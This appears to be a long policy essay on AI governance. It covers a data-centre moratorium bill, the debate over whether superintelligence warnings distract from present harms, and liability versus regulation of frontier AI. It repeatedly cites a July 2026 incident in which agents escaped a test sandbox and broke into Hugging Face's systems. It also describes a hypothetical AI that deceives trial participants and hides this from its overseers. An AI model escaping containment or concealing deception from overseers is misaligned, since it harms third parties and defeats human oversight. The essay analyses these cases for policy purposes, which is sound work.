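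The conditions for lifting the halt are just as mixed. Congress would first have to pass laws that require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and prevent job displacement. New data centres would have to create union jobs without raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and nearby communities would need the power to refuse them. These may be good policies, but a developer could satisfy every condition about jobs and electricity and still lose control of a model. The approval requirement is the closest to frontier risk, since it mentions "the future of humanity". But it applies to products before release, and the July attack came mainly from an unreleased prototype. It would also cover a narrow image reader that poses no such danger.

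The bill's own findings quote two proposals that are more precise than its moratorium, because they apply to a kind of AI system rather than a kind of building. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A later statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

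A defender of the bill could reply that one remedy for several harms is reasonable if the harms have a common cause, as when a clean water supply prevents several diseases. Nearly all modern AI depends on data centres, which are easier to find and inspect than software, and a halt would also put pressure on companies to accept the other laws. This reply answers the charge of equivocation for some of the findings, because data centres consume electricity directly and large new ones make larger models possible. The reply is weaker for surveillance and lost jobs, since police and employers could keep using today's systems on today's computers.

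Senator Sanders has since adopted a more specific remedy as well. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence alone.

### One metaphor for everything

Sinha, a contributing editor at the website Tech Policy Press, argues that the vocabulary of AI misleads lawmakers before they consider any particular bill. One of Sinha's main examples is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statement, such as an invented court case. Sinha draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls this use of the word a category mistake. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, so the word suggests that a language model normally perceives the truth and has had a temporary lapse. Sinha says, however, that the model predicts plausible text in the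 same way whether the result is true or false.

The choice of word matters for rules on deployed systems. If false statements are lapses, a court might reasonably wait for the developer to fix the fault. If they are a normal result of how the system works, lawyers should check every citation, however accurate the model has been so far.

Sinha makes a similar complaint about the July incident, which news reports described as "rogue agency" and "clandestine coordination". Such words encourage readers to picture a rebellious mind and can draw attention away from OpenAI's mistakes in setting up and monitoring the test. A lawmaker who pictures a rogue AI may look for a way to make machines obedient and overlook ordinary duties, such as testing whether a sandbox is secure and setting alarms that go off promptly.

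These metaphors conflate deployed and frontier AI by attributing both a false citation and a break-in to a mind that has gone wrong. The remedies have little in common. A lawyer can catch a false citation by looking it up, but Hugging Face had no chance to review the agents' work before they entered its systems.

Sinha's description of a language model as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" with no concept of truth or falsehood has a similar weakness. It describes how a model produces each word, but it is a poor guide to what an agent built on the model may do over several days. Each step of the July attack was a prediction of text, and Hugging Face still had to rebuild its machines. A legislator who hears only that AI predicts text could easily accept the dismissive argument that a text predictor cannot be dangerous. Describing plainly what the agents did avoids both errors. It also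 leaves open whether the agents had anything like intentions, which a legislator doesn't need to decide before requiring better containment.

### Why the confusion persists

Better vocabulary would only partly clear up the confusion, because the technology and the industry also contribute to it. One model often serves many products, so a true statement about Astra might concern a form-filling tool or a weapon. One product name can also cover several models. Someone who reads that ChatGPT gave foolish advice may not learn which model answered, and could judge frontier models by a much weaker one.

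The companies add to the problem because they sell everyday tools while trying to build superintelligence. Nine of the ten people listed at the start of Sanders's findings are company founders or executives, and some of them speak about both kinds of risk. In one entry, the bill quotes Amodei on both entry-level jobs and humanity receiving "almost unimaginable power". Meta offers AI products to the public, while its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently warned that humanity might not keep control of superintelligence. The companies have commercial reasons to cover this range, since customers want a reliable tool and investors want a share in something that will transform the economy. Listeners have to work out whether a chief executive's remark about "AI" is an advertisement, a forecast or a warning.

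Finally, "AI" has never had a single technical meaning. Sinha traces the phrase to a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose it largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, the dominant approach of the time. Sinha treats AI as what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept, one whose members have overlapping similarities but need not all share any one feature. A credit score and a language model both contain numbers that a computer fitted to data, and a language model and an agent may share the same weights, but a credit score and an agent that breaks into computers have much less in common. A sharper definition will not remove this variety, so a law has to specify which kinds of AI it covers.

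### Where the blurring is accurate

Some of the blurring reflects a real connection, since today's products and the most capable future systems belong to one line of development. One of the models in the July attack, for example, is now a public product. The executive order's rationale relies on this connection when it presents improving frontier systems as the beginning of Super Intelligence. Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, told Giella that the new term "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way, though Zidkia has a business interest in a flattering name.

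Evidence from deployed systems can therefore bear on frontier risk. If a public model evades its instructions and the developer trains the next one by similar methods, regulators have some reason to worry about that one too. Present weaknesses are a poorer guide, because they can disappear quickly. Astra's predecessor scored low on ARC-AGI-3, and anyone who inferred from this that such models could not reason would have been wrong within one generation.

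The connection doesn't extend to everything the law calls AI. General-purpose models develop into more capable general-purpose models, but nobody is developing a clinic's X-ray reader or a bank's credit score into a superintelligence. These narrow systems share some mathematics with Astra, but their failures are little evidence of whether its successors will stay under control. Even among general-purpose models, a shared line of development doesn't justify the same rules at every stage. A legislator who wants to restrict a present model because of what a later one might do needs evidence about how soon the dangerous ability will arrive and whether a restriction could still work after that.

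## Whether concern about advanced AI draws attention from present harms

A legislator who accepts that deployed and frontier AI pose different problems still has limited time for hearings on both. Many critics of the warnings about superintelligence believe that the two kinds of risk compete for attention and that the speculative kind is getting more of it. Their "distraction" argument combines three claims: that the warnings change what the public worries about, change where lawmakers spend effort, and serve the companies building the technology. Each claim needs its own evidence because any of them could be true while the others are false.

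### From the 2023 letters to the critics of AGI

The argument took its present form in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

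Researchers who study the harms of existing systems objected within weeks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects several of these replies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, described talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems, such as biased outputs and the loss of privacy. The editors of *Nature* agreed, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a view that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. In January 2024 the Brussels think tank CEPS published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*. It accused longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, of preferring to discuss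 hypothetical extinction rather than regulate the AI that hospitals and employers already use.

More recent critics focus on the idea of AGI itself. In the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls predictions of superintelligence "a strategy for power" that draws attention away from warehouse surveillance and automated weapons. Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". His research group, the Internet Governance Project, had argued in 2024 that the myth of an all-powerful AGI diverts resources from the risks of specific applications.

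Most of these critics contrast actual suffering with a theoretical danger, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made that contrast less clear.

### What the public worries about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested experimentally whether concern about advanced AI draws the public's attention from present harms. They ran three online surveys with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

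Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

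Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines. The last column gives a probability corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, because running many tests will produce some striking results by luck. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

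| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
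| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nearly all the ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted readers. The exception was in Study 2, where people who read the headlines about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. That result narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and every participant rated every statement, whereas participants in Study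 2 rated only one statement of each kind.

A large distraction effect on readers looks unlikely, though Hoes and Gilardi's data can't exclude a small one. Their paper's title states the finding more strongly than its results section, where they say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In Study 3, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

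These experiments provide less evidence about how news affects people in everyday life. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is much less exposure than three years of coverage. The researchers also chose what each group would read, so they could not detect whether editors drop stories about hiring software to run stories about extinction. And participants could rate both worries highly, whereas a legislative committee has limited time and must give up time on one issue to discuss the other.

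No direct replication of the experiments seems to have appeared. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats them as evidence that concern about advanced AI does not distract individuals from present harms, but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Other surveys are consistent with the experiments but add little. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who fear uncontrollable AI also tend to worry more about misinformation and weak regulation. One worry may lead to the other, or some people may simply be more anxious about technology.

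Campaigners have a practical reason to discuss both present harms and advanced AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk moved them least, while those about jobs and children moved them most. Someone who wants strict limits on frontier models may therefore do better by talking about unemployment, which is not what we would expect if concern about advanced AI drew attention from present harms. However, this approach encourages people to conflate deployed and frontier AI, because voters who respond to a message about jobs have not necessarily agreed to a rule about superintelligence.

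### Where lawmakers spend their effort

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, which a language model sorted by 24 kinds of risk. Privacy comes up in 184 of them and unfair discrimination in 87. AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the risk at the centre of most extinction scenarios, comes up in 38, the same number as environmental harm. Discrimination also gets fuller treatment, with 37 of the 87 documents setting out detailed measures, compared with 10 of the 38 on AI that pursues its own goals.

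Judging by these figures, federal lawmakers have not neglected discrimination to focus on AI escaping human control. But the comparison depends on what counts as a frontier risk. A separate category, AI with dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack, deception or helping to develop weapons, appears in 123 documents, which is more than mention discrimination. Many people who worry about frontier AI worry about these capabilities.

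If something is drawing federal attention away from patients and borrowers, the same data suggest that it is more likely to be national security than superintelligence. National security appears in 415 of the documents, health care and social assistance in 170, and finance and insurance in 93. Yet when researchers surveyed 272 experts, the median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks. The document count may understate lawmakers' attention to health care and finance, because it leaves out general medical and banking law, which already governs much of the use of AI in clinics and banks.

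None of this measures effort directly. A minor research bill counts as much as a major executive order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the classification, warns that its language model tends to mark documents as covering a risk when they only contain governance language. The count also stops six months before the July break-in. Most importantly, it combines six years into one total, so it can't show whether attention shifted away from present harms. Testing that would require yearly figures for enacted laws, staff and budgets by type of risk, and some way to estimate what those figures would have been without the warnings of 2023.

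O'Sullivan would object to counting documents at all, because what matters is which rules have force. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but O'Sullivan points out that its strongest duties fell on developers of models above a compute threshold, who had to share technical information with the government. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks. O'Sullivan also describes how philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, paid for AI safety research and encouraged supporters to take government jobs. Influence of that kind could change an agency's priorities without changing public opinion or the number of bills.

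This mechanism is plausible, and the experiments on newspaper readers don't test it. O'Sullivan's examples show where new effort went, but not that it came at the expense of labour inspectors or civil rights lawyers, who might have received nothing extra anyway. President Trump also revoked the Biden order in January 2025, so the duties that O'Sullivan considers its most forceful lasted little more than a year.

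Swoboda and colleagues offer counterexamples. The Biden order itself dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on faked images and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. California is the most informative of these cases because the same governor decided on both kinds of bill in the same year. In Europe, CEPS, an institute that thinks alarm about advanced AI misleads policymakers, conceded with relief that the drafters of the EU's AI Act had not been "swayed by the alarmism".

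### Whether the warnings serve the companies

According to O'Sullivan, executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that supports their case for huge investment and little regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly considers the promise of transforming society central to the companies' pitch to investors.

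Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the warnings caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. They add that powerful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down their dangers. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator that the company's agreements restricted staff from reporting safety risks. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. But it sets out its premises one by one, so a sceptic can check them.

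The whistleblower complaint damages O'Sullivan's case less than it appears to, because a company could talk freely about the fate of humanity and still discourage its staff from discussing a recent security lapse. The argument about investment also conflates a promise with a warning. The promise that AI will soon do most paid work helps to raise money, but it is unclear how much the warning adds.

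Events since then fit poorly with the claim that such warnings protect the companies from regulation. Senator Sanders's bill of March 2026 quoted AI executives' predictions as grounds for halting construction of their data centres. O'Sullivan expects talk of an all-powerful AGI to produce too little regulation, but the bill is closer to what the Internet Governance Project feared, which was that such talk would produce too much regulation and centralise control of the digital economy.

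The two forecasts can both come partly true if fear leads to licences so expensive that only the largest companies can afford them. Those companies would then face more regulation and less competition. Whether that happens depends on the cost and scope of the particular rule, which critics can examine without knowing executives' motives. Those motives are also weak evidence about whether a company's warning is correct. For example, a firm that sells flood defences has an interest in predicting floods, but its predictions may still be right.

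### The case that the two concerns support each other

Some writers reject the premise that attention to one kind of risk comes at the other's expense. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the issues are connected. In their view, people worried about superintelligence should care about today's policies and research collaborations because these could shape what is possible later, and people worried about privacy or bias could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also finds common technical ground, since both groups deal with systems whose workings nobody can easily inspect. Researchers on bias want transparency so that a rejected applicant can learn why, and researchers on loss of control want to see inside a model to check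 what it is doing.

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, published on the website Lawfare, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) propose oversight at every major stage, from design and training to changes made after release. A legislature would establish this oversight now for harms such as discrimination and amend the law as models improve, which is easier than passing a new statute. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal whether a chatbot produces abuse, how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

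They also argue that fear of catastrophe can bring money and votes from people who would not normally support a law on discrimination or privacy, whereas quarrels between the two camps may mean that neither gets what it wants. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) offers a little evidence for this. After hearing about both present problems and future risks, conservatives in the consultancy's sessions were grudgingly willing to accept government regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Their agreement in a test session does not show that Congress would pass such measures.

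The legal strategy works best when one inspection serves two purposes. It covers training as well as release, so it could in principle have applied to the July prototype. It works less well for narrow systems, because auditing hiring filters teaches an agency almost nothing about containing an AI agent that can break out of a sandbox.

The remedies also sometimes conflict. Swoboda and colleagues, who think the distraction argument mostly fails, concede that some views of current risk favour removing bias and abuse from training data, while some views of existential risk imply that this would be ineffective. Tokson and colleagues suggest that one benefit of rules on present harms is that they might deter open-source AI, which is hard to regulate. But Hugging Face's staff relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July attack, so a rule that discouraged such models could remove a defence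 as well as a danger.

### A fixed enforcement budget

Work on advanced AI and work on present harms compete most clearly when they share a fixed budget. An agency might have $40 million a year to enforce rules on AI in hiring, lending and consumer products. If the legislature also makes it responsible for frontier models without increasing its budget, and the agency assigns a fifth of its money to them, $8 million goes to frontier work and $32 million remains for its existing work. The agency will then not investigate some discriminating employers it would otherwise have investigated, even if its director cares about both problems.

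Concern about advanced AI may also enlarge the budget, as Tokson and colleagues hope. To keep spending $40 million on present harms while devoting a fifth of its budget to frontier models, the agency needs $50 million, an increase of 25 percent. If a quarter of the frontier work also helps with present harms, as a shared red-teaming exercise might, about $47 million is enough. The two concerns support each other when the extra money and the shared work together make up for what frontier work takes from present harms. If they don't, the critics are right about this agency, even if no voter has become less worried about discrimination.

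Governments also face shortages that more funding can't quickly fix. Few people can test a frontier model's ability to attack computer networks, and AI laboratories want to hire them too. Legislative time is even harder to increase.

Separate budgets would prevent the most direct form of diversion, in which money for addressing present harms is spent on advanced AI instead. If a medical regulator pays for its checks on AI image readers from its own funds, a scare about superintelligence does not reduce those funds unless the legislature deliberately moves the money. This is a practical reason to govern deployed and frontier AI separately, whether or not the warnings about superintelligence are correct. The drawback is some duplicated work, since two agencies may test the same model, one for what it tells a patient and the other for what it could do to a power grid.

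## Why the two kinds of risk put different questions to the law

Separate budgets prevent money for one kind of work from being spent on the other, but a legislature still has to decide what each agency should do with its share. The law has two basic ways to control a danger. Liability lets people act but makes them pay for the harm they cause, while regulation sets conditions they must meet before they act. The theoretical case for governing deployed and frontier AI differently is that liability works tolerably well for most deployed systems and badly for the worst frontier risks.

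### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared the two methods by who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that the law's existing choices are broadly sensible by this standard, because the features of typical accidents suit liability, while those of serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

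Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because the prospect of paying changes behaviour. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, and an accident would do harm h with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has the same expected cost, so the cheapest level of precaution for the company is also the best one for society. Shavell's later summary, *liability for accidents* (2008), shows that this holds under strict liability, where the injurer pays however careful it was. It also holds under the negligence rule, where the injurer pays only if it took too little care, provided that courts can determine the right level of care. Shavell's conditions matter because each can make the company's expected cost differ from society's.

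A company usually knows more than a government agency about its own product and what a precaution would cost. Liability uses that knowledge by leaving the choice of precautions to the company. It also uses what victims know, since they often notice the harm without an inspector's help. Both points apply to most deployed AI. Frontier developers also know more about their models than regulators do, but they may not know enough. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Shavell thinks regulation may be better when discovering the danger takes official effort, as it could with a model that only its developer's staff have seen.

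**Ability to pay.** Economists call a party judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it does. Such a party has too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in the risky activity. The maker of a hiring filter can usually afford to compensate the people the filter harms, though a small start-up behind a companion chatbot might not be able to. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI could cost more than any company is worth.

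**Escape from suit.** Parents often know which chatbot their child was using, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker. If an injurer will have to pay only with probability q, Shavell proposes raising damages from the amount of the harm, h, to h/q, so that the expected payment is still h.

A liability system costs money only after someone suffers harm, whereas regulators usually have to check safe products too. But estimates that Shavell cites put the administrative costs of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. There are thousands of deployed AI products, most of them harmless, so approving each one in advance would cost a great deal. Inspecting the few companies at the frontier would cost much less, especially relative to the harm at stake.

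### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a deployed tool causes 1,000 injuries a year at $50,000 each. Its maker owes $50 million a year and can pay it. A redesign that costs $10 million a year and prevents half the injuries would save the maker $25 million a year in damages, so the maker has a financial reason to adopt it even if no regulator requires it.

Suppose a frontier system has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $0.5 billion, or 5% of the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $5 billion to society but only $0.25 billion to the developer. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, society would benefit from it, but liability alone would not give the developer enough reason to buy it.

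The 5% is the developer's worth divided by the harm, so it stays the same however likely the disaster is. If the harm doubled to $20 trillion, the expected liability would still be $0.5 billion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in an essay for Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, say by killing a million people, the company has no further financial reason to avoid a larger one.

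These figures are invented, but harm on this scale has occurred. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. The $500 billion is probably generous, since a developer's market value would collapse after a catastrophe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that AI start-ups' assets are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and the skills of staff who are free to leave.

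Trout nevertheless doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. Alphabet and Microsoft, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, could survive a $20 billion liability. Trout places more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the benefit rivals get from any one company's safety research. These would weaken the effect of liability even on a company that could pay in full. Executives also have reasons to be careful that the calculation leaves out, including the risk to their own lives, but an overconfident executive may underestimate that risk too.

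### Evidence, burden of proof and borders

The invented tool causes about 83 injuries a month, so a redesign that halved them would show up in the records within a few months. There is no similar record for checking a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the annual chance was below 0.1%. Anyone judging a frontier system has to rely on capability tests, near misses and theoretical argument instead. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, in which nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. If that is true of frontier systems, nobody can calculate even the 0.1% figure used here.

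Records for deployed AI have a weakness too, because they can lag behind the technology. Trout and Koyejo's group reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, while insurance claims can take a year or more to influence insurers' decisions. If that pace continued for a year, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the time the claims affected those decisions.

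Regulators have the same difficulty predicting harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules written in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, so the law needs better remedies after harm occurs. This is a good argument when society can survive the first failure and learn from it. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for anyone to respond.

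Liability and licensing also assign the burden of proof differently. In a lawsuit, the injured person normally has to show that the system caused the harm and, under the negligence rule, that the company was careless. A company that applies for a licence has to show in advance that its system is acceptably safe. This difference mainly affects who has to collect the evidence when there is plenty of it, but it can decide the outcome when there is very little. If nobody can show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, the developer may proceed under liability but not under licensing.

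Strict liability reduces the victim's burden. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence because courts need not decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Weil adds that strict liability encourages developers to look for new safeguards, while negligence requires only well-established ones. Shavell's analysis supports this point, as it lists research among the activities that courts would struggle to include in a standard of care.

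Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. Lawsuits are expensive, so this is a serious worry for common, modest injuries. The worry matters less for catastrophes, where prevention is worth far more than compensation.

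National borders make the law harder to apply to frontier AI than to deployed AI. An employer that uses a hiring filter is usually subject to the same courts as the applicants it rejects, but an engineered pathogen could kill people in countries where the AI developer has no assets for a court to seize. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce one another's judgments, but concedes that this may not be feasible. Regulation is limited in a similar way, because one country's licence requirement does not bind a laboratory in another. Liability would also be much less effective if a state took over the leading laboratories. Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, points out that the law shields many governments from suits and that officials respond more to political than to economic incentives.

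### Rules on the use, the model and the developer

Lawmakers who choose regulation still have to decide what it should apply to.

| Target of the rule | What brings the rule into force | An example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use | Someone uses a system for a listed purpose | An employer must audit software before using it to rank applicants | Harm before release, and uses that nobody listed |
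| The model | A model passes a threshold of capability or training compute | A developer must test any model that can find unknown software flaws | Weak models in high-stakes jobs |
| The developer | A company passes a threshold of size or spending, or runs a certain kind of laboratory | A laboratory must secure its test systems and report escapes | Small developers, and customers who misuse a sound product |

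The argument for rules on use is that the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Curl and Rozenshtein compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on its application. According to Fry, the European Union's AI Act largely follows this approach, treating systems in hiring, education and law enforcement as high-risk and leaving minimal-risk systems unregulated.

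Rules on use suit most deployed AI because the people who control the setting can often prevent the harm most easily. A hospital can have a doctor check the software's reading of an X-ray, which the company that trained the underlying model cannot do. But a model under test has no customers and no listed use. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that product rules apply mainly when a model is released externally, so the models that laboratories use internally are among the least governed, though they are often the most capable. The European law imposes some duties during development, but it largely does not cover tools that a company builds only for its own use.

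A rule on the model can cover a dangerous capability whatever the owner plans to do with the model, but choosing what to measure is hard. Mehta proposes multiplying a model's effective training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A very capable model in a sealed sandbox would have almost no reach and would therefore score as almost harmless, so Mehta sets a minimum reach score for any model above a capability threshold. The July break-in illustrates the need for this minimum, because the agents' reach grew as soon as they escaped.

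A rule on the developer can cover security, staff conduct and experiments that involve several models. Mehta would designate certain AI laboratories for stricter requirements, as regulators do with banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. But Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules become less precise the further they are from the final use. A burden on the developer can raise the price or limit the abilities of every product built on its models, including the harmless ones.

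### Harms that do not fit the pattern

Companies escape liability for some harms from deployed AI because the victims never learn of them. Suppose a biased hiring filter wrongly costs 10,000 applicants $5,000 each. The total harm is $50 million, the same as in the earlier example. But if only one victim in 50 discovers the bias and sues, the company pays just $1 million. Shavell's formula would raise damages to $250,000 for each applicant who sues successfully, which restores the $50 million. This works only if some applicants sue and the court can estimate how many victims did not.

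Even victims who know about a harm may not sue, because a lawsuit can cost more than the harm itself. Shavell imagines a precaution that costs a hundredth as much as such a harm and would certainly prevent it. No one sues, so the injurer has no reason to take the precaution, although society would gain from it. Victims of psychological harm from chatbots may also struggle to prove their case because, as Curl and Rozenshtein explain, the company suspected of causing the harm often has sole control of the usage data they would need. For harms like these, audits and duties to disclose data are likely to achieve more than waiting for complaints.

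Harms from deployed AI can also happen all at once. According to Trout and Koyejo's group, three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. A single defect could therefore cause thousands of separate products to fail in the same week, and ordinary losses could add up to more than any of the companies involved can pay.

Some frontier harms, though, are small enough for courts to handle. OpenAI could easily pay for the known damage at Hugging Face, for example. But Hugging Face needed OpenAI's admission to know whom to hold responsible, and without it the courts might have been unable to deal with even this small a harm. The cost of repairs would also be a poor measure of how much worse a similar failure could have been.

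### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that liability can address catastrophic risks if courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. The proposal starts from the same problem as the calculation above, that most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large to compensate.

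Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

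American courts would now resist such awards. They generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. Here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil replies that state courts could change these doctrines, and that legislation could do so sooner and with more warning to developers.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem but argues that regulators face it too, with less information, because they must decide before anything has gone wrong. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers detailed safety rules, but it does not help a jury that hears one expert put the chance at 0.2% and another at 0.0002%, which would make the award either $2 billion or $2 million.

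The plan also depends on how often near misses occur. In Weil's example, the developer pays $2 billion only if the trial goes wrong and someone discovers why. If the chance of that is one in ten, the developer's expected punitive damages before deployment are $200 million. Shavell's formula would restore the full incentive by raising the award to $20 billion. If the chance is one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that the plan works badly if near misses are rare, but sees no strong reason to expect that they will be.

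Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A company could keep its AI out of clinical trials but do nothing about its tendency to deceive. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would tie punitive damages closely to how much the precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. That is the right test in principle, but it gives the jury another difficult estimate to make.

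### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an insurer willing to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. The developer would then bear the cost of the risk before any accident, and a more cautious party would have to approve the decision. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) prefers this to schemes in which developers choose and pay private auditors, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. Weil concedes that the requirement is a hybrid of liability and regulation. It takes effect at deployment, so it would not cover internal testing.

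Insurers already cover much of the risk from deployed AI, often unintentionally. Trout and Koyejo's group finds that most of the risk from AI agents falls under general policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, and that insurers have begun to add exclusions. The group thinks insurers could offer billions of dollars in explicit AI coverage by 2030 if they share incident data and test systems directly instead of relying on past claims.

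The insurance market is too small to cover catastrophes. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is 0.2% of the $10 trillion loss in the invented example. The combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover 11% of it. Standard policies also exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

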